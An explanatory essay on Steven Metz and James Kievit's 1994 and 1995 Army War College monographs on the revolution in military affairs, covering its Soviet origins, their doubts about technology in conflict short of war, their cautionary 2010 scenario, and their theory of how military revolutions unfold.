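# Steven Metz and James Kievit on the Revolution in Military Affairs in the 1990s

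## What was the revolution in military affairs, and what did Metz and Kievit set out to do?

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a sudden, large rise in military effectiveness that comes when new technology, methods and organisation change together. In the 1990s American defence analysts used the phrase mainly for the change that computers, sensors and guided weapons seemed to be bringing to war. Steven Metz and James Kievit, two analysts at the US Army War College, wrote two monographs on the subject. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War* (1994) they asked what the new technology would do against terrorists, insurgents and drug traffickers. In *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs* (1995) they examined how military revolutions happen and whether the United States should pursue this one. Writing alone, Metz extended the argument to robots in the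 article *The Next Twist of the RMA* (2000).

Metz and Kievit wrote in 1994 that dramatic change was clearly under way. Their doubts were about where the revolution led, what it was good for, and whether anyone in Washington had considered those questions.

### Soviet theory, American weapons

The idea of a revolution in military affairs came from Moscow. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on attacking in successive waves of troops, called echelons. The later waves would stay dispersed in the rear, where a nuclear strike could not catch them together, until the first wave had opened gaps for them. By the mid-1970s NATO had realised that its conventional defences could not hold against this. Its remedy was to find the later waves with new sensors and hit them with guided weapons long before they reached the front. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined much of the work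 on these sensors and weapons in a project called Assault Breaker.

American officers mostly saw the new weapons as a better way of stopping tanks, while Soviet theorists saw them as a break in the history of war. According to Dima Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* (2010), the Soviets had already identified two such breaks in the twentieth century, the first from tanks and aircraft and the second from nuclear weapons and missiles. They began to write about a third in the mid-1970s, before NATO's new doctrines had taken shape, so their work was more than a response to those doctrines, though the Western weapons gave them plenty of material.

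Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, became the leading voice. In *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, FitzGerald (1987) reviewed his publications and found a clear motive for his interest in conventional weapons that could do a nuclear weapon's job. Ogarkov had concluded that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited, and that the side struck first would always have enough warheads left to ruin the attacker. In a 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Red Star*, he described the new conventional weapons as "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction".

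The Soviets called the machinery the "reconnaissance-strike complex". *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the Washington defence research institute CSBA, describes its three parts as missiles that scatter guided submunitions, radar that can watch a wide area for targets, and automated command to connect the two. The Soviet Union had neither the technology nor the flexibility to build much of this itself. Metz wrote in 2000 that the Soviets had played "the role of Marx rather than Lenin" in the revolution.

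### Marshall's office and the Gulf War

American intelligence agencies read and translated the Soviet writings but largely missed their significance. In the companion chapter, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky quotes an official forecast that none of the new technologies, alone or combined, would revolutionize warfare in the 1980s. But the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit under Andrew Marshall that compared the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals, came to accept the Soviet view.

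Even in Marshall's office, the first response was tactical. He recalls in his foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, that because the Soviets seemed so worried about reconnaissance-strike complexes, his office thought it useful to worry them further by investing more in such systems. Around the end of 1990 he finally asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. The two men met on 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg if they saw one. In July 1992 Krepinevich circulated an assessment concluding that the Soviets were probably right. It was published in full a decade later.

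By then the Gulf War had given a much larger audience evidence for the idea. An American-led coalition had beaten a large army quickly and with few losses. Metz and Kievit describe the vision that followed, in which American forces would strike anywhere with precision and in relative safety, against enemies "electronically confused into submission".

Krepinevich was much more cautious about the war than many of the people it excited. The United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems, and still realised only a fraction of their potential. It had trouble finding mobile Scud missiles and telling what its bombs had destroyed. The Iraqis had not used many simple countermeasures that a later enemy would. Krepinevich compared the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle that hinted at what tanks might do, and put the United States somewhere in the equivalent of the early 1920s. Metz and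 Kievit mention an even less flattering reading, which one lopsided victory could neither confirm nor rule out: perhaps Desert Storm was a very well trained army winning at the end of the *old* revolution, the one that began with blitzkrieg.

Krepinevich had used the Soviet phrase "military-technical revolution". Too many readers took it to mean that the revolution consisted of gadgets, so at about this time the Pentagon switched to "revolution in military affairs", also a Soviet phrase.

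### What counts as a revolution

Metz and Kievit quote a definition of a military revolution from Krepinevich's article *Cavalry to Computer* (1994). Such a revolution occurs when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts and a changed organisation, in a way that fundamentally alters the conduct of conflict. The result is a dramatic rise in effectiveness, "often an order of magnitude or greater".

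Krepinevich insisted that a revolution in military affairs requires four things to change together: technology, the military systems that embody it, the way forces operate, and the way they are organised. No single change is enough, as his account of gunpowder artillery shows. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers around 1330, but for most of a century they had little effect, and besieged cities still surrendered mostly because they ran out of supplies. Then gunmakers lengthened the barrels and found cheaper iron, and powder improved. In the 1420s city after city began to surrender to bombardment. Armies formed siege trains to move and operate the guns, and defenders who could no longer trust their walls had to come out and fight in the open.

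The definition is weak on how quickly a revolution must happen. Metz and Kievit wrote in 1994 that revolution "in its purest sense" brings change that is permanent, fundamental and rapid. Krepinevich did not require the whole transition to be rapid. He put the move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships at about half a century but still considered it a revolution, because the recognition that the old ways no longer worked came fairly suddenly. This is reasonable as history, but it makes the claim that a revolution is under way very hard to refute, since its proponents can always tell a sceptic to wait. In a memorandum of May 1994, available as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall called the coming revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one.

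Others defined the term differently. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler reserved it for changes in a whole civilisation, so they found only two in history, one agricultural and one industrial. Krepinevich found as many as ten since the fourteenth century.

### The four marks of the 1990s revolution

Analysts agreed more about the revolution in front of them than about revolutions in general. In the summary of their 1995 monograph Metz and Kievit list four marks of it. (In the body they fold the second into the third and count three.)

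The first was stand-off precision strike, which means hitting a chosen target accurately from beyond the enemy's reach. Accuracy had always fallen with distance, though the compound bow, the rifled barrel and the guided missile had each extended accurate range. Some analysts now expected long-range strikes to replace close combat instead of supporting it. Metz and Kievit thought this was the least radical of the changes, since much of the equipment was already in service or soon would be.

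Better command, control and intelligence came next. Commanders tend to lose control of complicated operations. With satellites, sensors and computers, a headquarters might direct attacks across a whole theatre of war at the same time, whereas earlier commanders had to direct them one after another.

Information warfare, the third mark, means attacking or defending the means by which a side collects, processes and passes on information. Its advocates drew on the Tofflers to argue that agricultural societies fought over land, and industrial societies tried to wear down each other's capacity to supply armies. They concluded that societies that depend on information should be expected to attack information. An enemy that depends more on it has more to attack, so the method looked promising against an advanced rival. Metz pointed out in 2000 that the same dependence made the United States a promising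 target. In 1995 there was no agreement on what information warfare meant for strategy, and many Defense Department analysts saw it as a way to make ordinary strikes work better.

The last feature was nonlethality, meaning fewer deaths on all sides. This would come partly from precision and partly from nonlethal weapons, which disable people or equipment without killing. Proposed weapons included acoustic devices, high-power microwaves, foams, glues and substances that make roads too slippery to use. By 1995, American troops had taken early versions of some of these weapons on peace operations.

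Many analysts expected a second stage that would dwarf the first. It might include robots, psychotechnology (Metz and Kievit's word for technology that changes people's perceptions, beliefs or attitudes) and what Martin Libicki called fire-ant warfare, in which swarms of small, cheap, networked weapons and sensors attack. Metz and Kievit were reporting other people's expectations, but their own hypotheses also include robots and psychotechnology.

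### Why Washington liked the idea

After the Cold War the United States was cutting its forces quickly, but its strategy still required it to be able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. The obvious solution was to get more effect from fewer troops, and Metz and Kievit say that increased effectiveness at reduced cost had become "an obsession". Senior officers were unusually open to suggestions. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, posted a message on the Internet giving his email address and inviting the public to tell him what the technology revolution meant for strategy.

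Some people who spoke of an RMA saw it as a way to carry out the two-war strategy with a smaller force, while others used it to attack that strategy. Mazarr (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, complained that the Pentagon's latest review of its needs had simply copied the last war, since the force it proposed for one regional conflict, with four to five Army divisions and 100 heavy bombers, was almost exactly the one sent to Desert Storm. Marshall thought planners focused too much on middling opponents in the near term and too little on major competitors who might appear in 20 or 30 years. He was willing to shrink the force further to pay for longer-term work.

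Americans saw wars on television, and their tolerance for casualties seemed low. Force was becoming harder to use just as the United States had more of it than any other country. According to Metz and Kievit, most RMA analysts considered this low tolerance for casualties the key variable. The strategist Edward Luttwak hoped for "armed yet virtually bloodless interventions". Interventions that killed few people could also begin sooner, and some people argued that peacekeepers with mostly nonlethal weapons might have stopped the conflict in Bosnia from growing into open war.

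FitzSimonds (1995), writing from inside Marshall's office, warned in *The Coming Military Revolution* that if officers kept saying Americans would not tolerate a long war, it could become true, and that enemies were listening.

Advocates also hoped to delay the arrival of a peer competitor, a rival state with armed forces about as advanced as those of the United States. If the United States kept improving its forces, other governments might decide that catching up was too expensive to try. This assumed that a rival would have to compete in the same way.

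### Two analysts and their complaint

Metz was a political scientist with a doctorate from Johns Hopkins. He studied insurgency, the Third World and what the Army then called "operations other than war", so he knew the kinds of war that the revolution's advocates tended to leave out. Kievit was a lieutenant colonel in the Corps of Engineers who had taught history at West Point. He had also worked as a force-structure analyst, calculating how many units of which kinds an army needs, so he knew how an army creates units to carry out an idea.

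Metz and Kievit both worked at the Strategic Studies Institute, the research institute of the Army War College at Carlisle Barracks, Pennsylvania, where the Army educates senior officers. There was enthusiasm for the RMA at the institute too. In April 1994 it devoted its annual strategy conference to the subject, with help from Marshall's office, and it published Mazarr's paper from that conference weeks before the first Metz and Kievit monograph. Its analysts wrote in their own names. Each monograph opens with a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the policy of the Army, the Defense Department or the government, so neither is evidence of what the Army planned to do.

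Metz and Kievit complained that analysts had described the revolution at length without developing a theory of it, and had focused on its opportunities and neglected its risks, costs and side effects. Most writers assumed that the world would stay roughly as it was and went straight to discussing programmes and equipment. In 1995 Metz and Kievit wrote that few analysts had set the revolution in its wider theoretical and historical context, and named only Krepinevich and Jeffrey Cooper as exceptions.

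This was a little harsh as a description of everyone in the field. Krepinevich had worried about countermeasures in 1992, and FitzSimonds published a list of risks in the same summer as the second monograph. But the complaint had some basis. Krepinevich's assessment raised four issues for senior defence officials, which Marshall lists in his foreword: how to identify the right innovations, how to foster them, how to change the way the Pentagon buys equipment, and how to involve allies. All four are about how to carry out a revolution, not whether to have one. Metz and Kievit observed that many analysts expected this to be the first military revolution made on purpose. If so, somebody had to decide that it was worth making, and they wanted two questions answered first. One was "Do we truly want a revolution?" and the other was whether the long-term benefits would outweigh the costs and risks.

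## What did they expect technology to do against terrorists, insurgents and traffickers?

In their 1994 monograph, Metz and Kievit used "conflict short of war" to mean terrorism, insurgency, drug trafficking, peace enforcement and similar violence below the level of conventional war. They expected the new technology to achieve much less in these conflicts than in conventional war, and they thought the drawbacks of a full revolution might outweigh its benefits for Americans.

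Metz and Kievit first considered how the enemy was changing. During the Cold War the typical small war was a Marxist insurgency backed by Moscow or Beijing. The Army's 1990 manual still taught officers to fight it by helping the threatened government reform until its people accepted it as legitimate, while soldiers held off defeat long enough for the reforms to work. Metz and Kievit admired this doctrine but thought it dealt with a kind of war that was disappearing. They predicted that many if not most Third World states would break up, and that warlords, militias and criminal organisations would hold much of the power even in those that formally survived. Some insurgents would fight for money, and others to remake a society's beliefs. They expected the United States mostly to try to contain these conflicts rather than address their causes, and thought its own territory might no longer be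 safe from them.

### Raids and everything else

Raids were the main exception to Metz and Kievit's doubts about technology. A raid destroys something the enemy values, and the United States usually wants everyone to see it. New sensors could find the target, simulators could rehearse the attack, and automated command could make the strikes land at almost the same time. Metz and Kievit called raids "mid- to high-intensity operations writ small", because the capabilities that let a force hit an army accurately from beyond its reach also let it carry out a raid.

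The hard part of counterterrorism is finding a few people. Metz and Kievit quote a former head of French intelligence, Count de Marenches, who said precise intelligence about individuals could matter more than precision munitions. Software might expose links between suspects. An Israeli drone had already followed a car full of fleeing terrorists back to their base so that aircraft could destroy it. More speculative ideas included altering television broadcasts to deny terrorists publicity and gluing car bombs to the street.

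Metz and Kievit thought drug traffickers were more exposed than terrorists because they relied more on radios, mobile phones and computers. American agencies might watch the computer networks of offshore banks for laundered money and, if they wished, empty the accounts. Better sensors could make it routine to track the speedboats that collected drugs from aircraft offshore. Tiny robots might search whole ships, and "bio-mechanical bugs" dropped from the air might find and kill drug crops.

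For peace enforcement, Metz and Kievit imagined sensors and robots patrolling a strip of land between the two sides, with stand-off weapons to keep them apart. Fewer peacekeepers would die, so their governments might leave them in place long enough for a political settlement. In counterinsurgency, simulators could train local security forces, and precision weapons could cut off the insurgents' outside supplies without an American presence that might make the local government look like a puppet. Many of the same tools would also help when the United States sponsored the insurgents.

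This part of the monograph mostly lists devices and makes little argument about them. Metz and Kievit took many of the devices from other people's work, including Winn Schwartau's book on information warfare, a RAND workshop and a National Research Council study of future Army technology. They mostly wrote about what the devices "could" or "might" do, and they gave no costs or test results. They concluded that "there is probably no imminent RMA in this arena", but little in the list supports this. Their support comes from the discussion that follows, on obstacles at home and the enemy's likely responses. In a note, they acknowledged a contrary view from a 1993 study by Mazarr and others at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which had suggested that new sensors would help unconventional operations as much as conventional ones.

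### A locator for Americans abroad

Metz and Kievit worked out the evacuation of civilians from a foreign crisis more fully than any other operation. Much of the difficulty is timing. Officials want Americans out of a war zone early because they can become hostages, and their deaths could push Washington into a fight it would prefer to avoid. But an open evacuation signals that the United States takes the crisis seriously and may be clearing the way to use force, so officials also have a reason to wait. Diplomats and business people make the timing harder by ignoring warnings and staying until the last moment.

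The military then has to work out who is there, contact them, find a safe route and judge what threatens it. Metz and Kievit expected this to become harder. With robots and better communications, companies would need fewer employees in dangerous places, but those who remained would be more isolated and dispersed.

Metz and Kievit suggested an "individual position locator device", derived from the electronic bracelets used to monitor some offenders and parolees. It would continuously report the wearer's position to a central data bank. Later versions might be permanently implanted under the skin to make them harder for a kidnapper to remove, though Metz and Kievit add that some terrorists might be willing to cut off part of a hostage to do so. The device could switch on automatically when a traveller left through an American airport, or when the military sent an evacuation code to the region.

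Suppose that a government begins to collapse. The data bank shows where each American is. A message to each person's locator, which by this time might also work as a two-way wrist radio, tells them to prepare to leave, which avoids a public announcement that could inflame the crisis. Drones scout several roads at once, making it harder for anyone to interfere with the evacuation. When soldiers arrive, equipment that queries the locators helps them tell Americans from everyone else. If they have to fight, a small team with stand-off weapons might do what in 1994 required a company or even a battalion.

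All this works only if the government knows where its citizens are. Metz and Kievit therefore asked whether the device would be compulsory and, if so, whether tourists as well as people working abroad would have to carry it. They also asked whether Americans would accept officials being able to know every move they made. If the device could be activated remotely, they asked, how would people know that it worked only outside the United States, or that nobody was using the wrist radio to listen to their conversations?

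They left these questions open. Evacuation is about the most benign use of the technology in the monograph, since it tracks people in order to rescue them, but even here the government would need a record of private citizens' movements.

### Money, sponsors and American values

The first obstacle was the Pentagon. Metz and Kievit cite Stephen Peter Rosen, who studied how armed forces innovate, for the view that large bureaucracies are designed not to change. Victory in the Cold War had made change harder, because most people saw nothing that needed fixing. No powerful institution championed preparing for conflict short of war. Civilian and military leaders feared that any money spent on it would come out of the budget for conventional forces. Much conventional equipment would be useful in small wars too, but fighting insurgents, terrorists and traffickers also required some special tools,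 and there was little money for those.

Metz and Kievit thought that defeat or disaster could inspire a serious effort, as could an active and powerful group of visionaries among senior officers and officials.

American values were another kind of obstacle. One proposal was to use radio-frequency weapons to disable the electronics of aircraft suspected of carrying drugs. This would be easier to deny than a missile attack, but Metz and Kievit argued that the denial could fool only the American public, since traffickers would soon notice that their planes crashed after meeting government aircraft. The public would see the downing of a suspect's plane as execution without trial, and would give little weight to the argument that the crash, not the weapon, had killed the pilot. The secret would not last either, because a trafficker could land and challenge the method in court, or arrange to broadcast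 the last radio messages from a plane carrying no drugs.

Here Metz and Kievit considered the political effects of using a weapon, which they rarely did when listing devices. They had similar doubts about biological weapons aimed at one ethnic group, which they thought most Americans would reject except in a war for national survival. To overcome such objections, they wrote, "an ethical and political revolution may be necessary to make a military revolution".

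### How enemies would respond

Metz and Kievit expected these opponents to counter a stronger force by different means instead of copying it, which strategists call an asymmetric response. They wrote about this more definitely than about the technology, often using the word "will".

Since Americans cared little about most of these conflicts, an enemy only had to make involvement more painful than the public and Congress would tolerate. It would kill off-duty soldiers and perhaps attack inside the United States. It would sabotage computer systems, and terrorists would get in through cyberspace as well as international airports. It would also hire public relations firms and campaign through immigrant communities and sympathetic American groups.

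Enemies would also target America's allies. In a conventional war, a coalition can give its weakest member an unimportant job, but this is usually impossible in a counterinsurgency because the weak ally is often the government the coalition is trying to save. Metz and Kievit's example was South Vietnam, where American understanding of guerrilla war could not rescue an incompetent and repressive elite. An enemy that undermined the local government might never need to confront American forces.

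Metz and Kievit thought camouflage and deception would be the best countermeasures against American troops in the field. A foreign sponsor might supply just enough technology to cause trouble, as happened when the Afghan guerrillas received Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Other groups would give up electronic communication, send written or spoken messages, and organise themselves in small cells. Saddam Hussein had been an ideal opponent for the new American forces because tyrants who fear coups centralise their armies, but Metz and Kievit wrote that future insurgents, terrorists and traffickers "will not be so stupid".

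This is a good argument because sensors, however much they improve, cannot intercept a phone call that nobody makes. But Metz and Kievit said little about what the enemy would lose. Couriers are slow, and separate cells are hard to coordinate. Earlier in the monograph, they had predicted that insurgents and traffickers would use rapid global communications to learn from one another and even form alliances, which would be hard to do without electronics. Metz and Kievit did concede that decentralisation would reduce the technology's effectiveness but not necessarily eliminate it.

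### A "history" written from 2010

The United States could accept modest improvements within these limits, or it could seek a complete revolution by changing its strategy, institutions and values to get the most from the technology. Metz and Kievit thought the second course was full of hidden dangers, and to show them they wrote an imaginary history of the revolution as told in 2010. They introduced it as a possibility, "not a prediction and certainly not a preference". They cared less about how likely any one scenario was than about the connections it brought out.

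Krawczyk (1995), writing in the conspiracy magazine Nexus, misread the monograph as evidence of a covert campaign against American citizens. *Big Brother's Recipe for 'Revolution in Military Affairs'* quoted Metz and Kievit's sentence about deliberately engineering a revolution but left out the warning that follows it.

The imaginary historian approves of nearly everything he describes. In his account of the mid-1990s, terrorists adopt biotechnology and sabotage computer networks, peacekeeping missions turn violent, and several allied governments collapse. A small group of officers, officials and experts decides that the old approach has failed and proposes a replacement called "Dynamic Defense". Under it, the United States stops trying to resolve foreign conflicts and acts early, usually in secret, to keep them from reaching its own territory. In 2000 the group wins over the president-elect,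 a former entrepreneur in "perception-molding" systems for advertisers.

The new president abolishes the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA, among others, and replaces them with two organisations, one to prevent conflict and the other to contain it. The second combines soldiers, police, diplomats and intelligence officers, because the revolutionaries no longer find it useful to distinguish war from crime. Personal courage loses its importance in the armed forces, which now seek officers from Caltech and MIT more than from West Point.

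The revolutionaries also have to change American values. They persuade the president and key members of Congress that traditional American ethics are an obstacle, and a sophisticated publicity campaign weakens the public's attachment to privacy. This is fairly easy, because fear of crime has already started the process and the military has been helping the police since the late 1990s. The laws then change too. The government monitors foreign students and scientific exchanges, and drops its objections to manipulating the minds of enemies, including potential enemies at home.

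The historian's favourite success is an operation in Cuba in 2005. Castro fell ten years earlier, the elected government is corrupt and inept, and a rebellion has begun. Most of its front-line fighters once served in Castro's army or security forces. Washington sends all electronic communication in and out of the island through a filter at Fort Meade, the National Security Agency's headquarters, where officials can read and alter it. Computers identify likely supporters of the rebels around the world, simulate their personalities and design a psychological campaign for each. A computer-generated rebel leader appeals to active sympathisers as part of a global ruse. American agencies leave the real leaders in place so they can map the leaders' contacts, and they set the leaders against one another.

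In the scenario, fake television broadcasts show the rebel leaders as disoriented and psychotic. American forces attack neutral targets, and computer-generated rebel leaders claim responsibility. Some of the raids never happen. All food supplies contain a long-lasting sedative, and cruise missiles spread sedatives in areas that direct American relief does not reach. The dose is higher where rebel activity is strong. Americans in Cuba leave without difficulty because the government has tagged them all with the locator, which is now one part of a much larger system of control. The rebellion fades to a level that does not threaten the United States. The president quiets any criticism at home by letting Americans adopt more Cuban orphans.

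By 2010, however, the advantage is shrinking. Enemies cannot match American forces overall, but they have learned to exploit a single weakness, the public's distaste for death, by simple means. An attack on St. Louis has left damage that will take decades to clean up. Drugs and psychotechnology from the foreign campaigns have reached the black market and are turning up in American schools and workplaces. A protest movement called the New Humanitarianism is growing. Members of the armed forces who no longer feel bound to stay out of politics have founded a party, the Eagle Movement, and the established parties seem likely to give in to it.

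The scenario cannot show that any of this would happen, but it connects dangers that the earlier discussion treated separately. Merging the army with the police makes operations abroad more efficient but also removes the habits that keep soldiers out of politics.

### Beliefs as targets

Metz and Kievit concluded that purely military innovation nearly always matters less in conflict short of war, because fighting is a smaller part of the struggle. The French in Algeria and the Americans in Vietnam had found that military superiority did not decide the outcome. The important targets in a conventional war include troop concentrations, headquarters and transport, but conflicts short of war usually depend on images, beliefs and attitudes, which precision weapons cannot hit. Metz and Kievit therefore considered psychotechnology much more important in these conflicts than better strike weapons.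 They wanted research into using artificial intelligence and information systems to influence opinion, mobilise public support and sometimes "demobilize" it.

Metz and Kievit even suggested testing the political acceptability of psychotechnology by using it first in humanitarian relief, which is uncomfortable to read a few pages after their story of the Cuban operation, in which the food supplies contain a sedative. The most sensible reading is that a revolution in this kind of conflict would require psychotechnology, and that Americans should keep this in mind when deciding whether they want one. But Metz and Kievit put research on the technology and debate about its ethics on the same agenda, and insisted only that both should come before changes to forces and doctrine. In 1995 they repeated the warning that a government could use such tools as easily on domestic problems as on foreign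 ones.

Metz and Kievit wanted a public debate about the ethics of the new technology. Strategic bombing and nuclear weapons had already forced Americans to adapt their rules about the use of force, and the two men expected the new technology to do so again. They thought the armed forces should help start the debate, because the military understood the technology best, but should not settle it alone.

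Metz and Kievit's last worry was that a revolution might happen without anyone deciding on it. New devices and concepts, each apparently harmless, might add up to a change as deep as a deliberate revolution. Domestic policy could have the same effect. If Americans gave up some privacy to fight crime and drugs, it would be "an easy step" to accept more intrusion into the minds of foreign enemies. This is plausible, but it weakens their own remedy of public debate, because a debate needs a proposal to argue about and gradual change may never produce one.

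## How did they think military revolutions work, and should the United States pursue this one?

Metz and Kievit argued in 1995 that a government's influence over a military revolution depends on its type. A state that understands a minor revolution, which changes the battlefield, can shape it or even decline it. It can only adapt to a major revolution, which changes whole societies.

Metz and Kievit wanted a theory of military revolutions because they thought planners always work from a theory, knowingly or not. The officers who picked nuclear targets for Strategic Air Command may never have read the nuclear theorists of the 1950s, but their plans reflected those theorists' ideas. Planners for the new revolution had no comparable theory to draw on. Metz and Kievit offered 20 hypotheses for other analysts to confirm or reject.

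### Two revolutions or ten?

Metz and Kievit thought the Tofflers' count of two military revolutions and Krepinevich's count of ten could both fit within a broad enough theory, because one major revolution can contain several minor ones. Napoleon's divisions and corps and the rifled weapons of later in the nineteenth century each changed how armies fought, but both belonged to a wider change in politics, society and the economy.

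Depending on their circumstances, states could often skip minor revolutions, such as those that produced amphibious forces and panzer armies, without great risk. But every country that wanted to remain a serious military power had to raise a mass army and find factories, at home or abroad, to supply it.

Metz and Kievit wrote that minor revolutions usually take less than ten years and major ones longer. By that test, some of the ten revolutions Krepinevich identified were major, since he put the arrival of nuclear missiles at about fifteen years and some of the others took longer. Even blitzkrieg, which Metz and Kievit used repeatedly as an example, took the Germans from 1918 to 1940 to develop. Whether a state can safely decline to pursue a revolution is a better test than how long the revolution takes, though the answer is often clear only in hindsight.

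Metz and Kievit proposed that the microchip was driving a minor revolution in the 1990s and that robotics and psychotechnology would drive the next. Minor revolutions would follow one another so closely that change would seem continuous. These changes, together with biotechnology, were "potentially" the start of a major revolution.

### Blitzkrieg, from defeat to imitation

Metz and Kievit described a military revolution as a cycle that starts from a stable period. Leaders who feel safe seldom want to disturb that stability, because nobody who starts a revolution knows where it will lead. In modern times, defeat or fear of falling behind has usually prompted revolutions. After 1918, the Germans recognised that they were unlikely to achieve their political aims without another war, and that they could not win one with the forces they had.

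A revolution also needs visionaries with the power to carry it out. Germany let its visionaries rewrite doctrine, tactics and training. Britain and France only tolerated theirs, though anyone reading J.F.C. Fuller, Basil Liddell Hart and Charles de Gaulle in the 1920s and 1930s would have expected one of those two countries to master the new warfare. Reformers make false starts, so they need protection while they experiment. The Germans were safe to experiment because their enemies were also pursuing ideas that failed, such as the French effort to perfect the set-piece battle.

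Metz and Kievit said a military revolution reaches "critical mass" when its ideas, organisation and technology fit together. The technology is often the least distinctive part. According to Krepinevich, British and French armoured forces in 1940 were about as large and as good as Germany's, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios, but the Germans had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together and had created units to do it.

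The revolutionary state then has its greatest advantage, and may be tempted to fight before others catch up. Metz and Kievit suggested reading Hitler's attacks on France and the Soviet Union this way. Some in the German military argued against the timing of both campaigns, but Hitler believed his advantage would only shrink. The Soviets nearly lost in 1941 and 1942, then copied German methods and eventually used them to beat the Germans.

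Once others have responded, innovation slows and the revolution culminates. In the consolidation that follows, armies with similar weapons and methods gain an edge mainly through better training and leadership, and political and economic strength matters more than purely military power. Metz and Kievit listed Nazi Germany with Genghis Khan and Napoleon among the military pioneers who ultimately failed.

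Colin Gray's *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006) gives reasons to be careful with this example. Gray, a strategist at the University of Reading, wrote it for the same Army institute as Metz and Kievit, though he does not mention them. He argues that the German victory of 1940 depended heavily on the French high command's incompetence and on some old-fashioned infantry fighting. He also thinks that the will to fight usually comes before confidence in a new weapon, and that Hitler was determined to go to war almost regardless of method. If he is right, blitzkrieg may explain the timing of Hitler's attack but not his decision to go to war.

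The cycle also implies that the United States was unlikely to start a revolution in 1995, since it had just won a war and had no serious rival. Metz and Kievit accepted this, and wrote that the time was not ripe for a full transformation of the American military. In 2000 Metz suggested that the American military revolution had begun with defeat in Vietnam. The officers who rebuilt the Army afterwards wanted to restore its effectiveness with a fast-moving doctrine that General Patton would have recognised, and they started a revolution by accident. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because most armies have been defeated at some point.

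### Which hypotheses can be tested?

Metz and Kievit's firmest prediction was that rivals would respond to military breakthroughs faster than in the past. Before modern times a response could take decades or centuries, but they expected better communications and quicker reorganisation to make any lead brief. Cases in Krepinevich's article roughly fit this prediction. The French did not exploit the infantry methods that had beaten them at Crécy in 1346 until late in the fifteenth century. Napoleon's rivals needed at least a decade to compete with his army, and the Soviets answered blitzkrieg within a few years.

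Metz and Kievit also proposed that asymmetric responses "may" be harder to counter than imitation. At various times France and Germany tried to offset British battleships with submarines, torpedo boats and fast commerce raiders. The starkest example was the guerrilla "people's war" of Mao and the Vietnamese general Giap. The claim about asymmetric responses is weaker because "may" is consistent with any result, but one could still compare how long armies took to overcome each kind of response.

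Metz and Kievit's most interesting hypothesis distinguished effectiveness in combat from usefulness in strategy. Rifles gave Victorian Britain a decisive advantage over poorly armed tribesmen. But they made British troops relatively less effective against Europeans with similar rifles, because superior training and discipline mattered less at long range. In the American Civil War, infantry with rifles could defeat cavalry but could not win decisively against other infantry with rifles, so battles did less to determine the outcome of the war.

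Metz and Kievit wrote that a revolution "may either decrease or increase" the strategic usefulness of force, a claim no evidence could contradict. The Civil War example supports a narrower and more useful claim, that a weapon can make war less decisive once both sides have it.

### Four risks and four reasons

Metz and Kievit traced the American faith in military technology to the country's early shortage of skilled labour, which had led Americans to rely on machines. They listed four risks of pursuing the current revolution vigorously and four reasons to pursue it anyway.

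The new force should be much more effective against some middling opponents. It would work best against an enemy with rigid, centralised decision-making that fought with tanks, conventional artillery and manned aircraft, which are easy to detect. But one risk was that the most likely or most dangerous enemies would be nothing like this. Insurgents and terrorists were hard to find and target, as Metz and Kievit had argued in 1994. Terrorists also need to succeed only occasionally, while the public expects counterterrorism to be nearly flawless. An advanced enemy, meanwhile, could have equally accurate weapons. Metz and Kievit anticipated the reply that an older kind of force would do no better. They answered that the money for the new force would have to come from other uses. This is correct, but without figures it is hard to judge how much it matters.

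Metz and Kievit thought the new force would also be easier for politicians to use because it would kill fewer people. They counted this as a benefit but feared that leaders would rely on force too much, especially if American economic power continued to decline. Napoleon and Hitler had neglected political and economic strength, so they had nothing to fall back on when their military superiority faded.

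Deterrence posed a similar difficulty. Ho Chi Minh and Saddam Hussein had both expected politics to restrain American power, and a force less subject to political limits might deter such leaders better. But an American military that could act without allies might also alarm those allies. Metz and Kievit drew on the French social theorist Auguste Comte, who speculated that early humans divided up their work to keep the peace, since people are less likely to attack those whose skills they need.

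The remaining reason to pursue the revolution was fear of falling behind. Attitudes, organisations and training are harder to change than technology and take far longer, so a country that starts late may stay behind for years. The risk was that American effort would push others to look for countermeasures, perhaps including new biological and chemical weapons. It might even help a peer competitor to emerge. The battleship Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and a comparable American weapon might give rivals a fresh start.

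Metz and Kievit wrote that when other states pursue revolutionary developments, "the United States must also". This is hard to reconcile with their theory that a state can sometimes decline a minor revolution, since they had described the current one as minor. Their summary calls the reasons for pursuit "even more pressing" than the risks, so they were less neutral than their balanced lists of reasons and risks suggest.

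### The wrong enemy

A force that concentrates on one kind of enemy may lose to another, which Metz and Kievit called the band-width problem. For most of the Middle Ages only another knight could seriously threaten a well-equipped knight, until archers and pikemen began to destroy armies of knights at Agincourt and elsewhere. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to avoid the expense of large standing forces, and by the end of the decade the United States was badly equipped for guerrilla war. Metz and Kievit saw the same danger in Force XXI, the Army's modernisation programme, because most descriptions of it sounded to them like a tank battle against the Warsaw Pact with new technology added.

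The Army would need very different forces against other enemies. If the main threat came from militias, terrorists and criminals, its combat troops might all be Special Forces, working in small units led by scientists and "high-tech policemen". The total force might still be large, because such conflicts take many people and a long time. Some of these enemies could also be niche opponents, able to match the United States in only one form of conflict, such as information warfare.

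Colin Gray shared Metz and Kievit's doubt about weak enemies. According to Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, Gray thought in 1996 that precision strike might play only a supporting role in most low-intensity conflicts.

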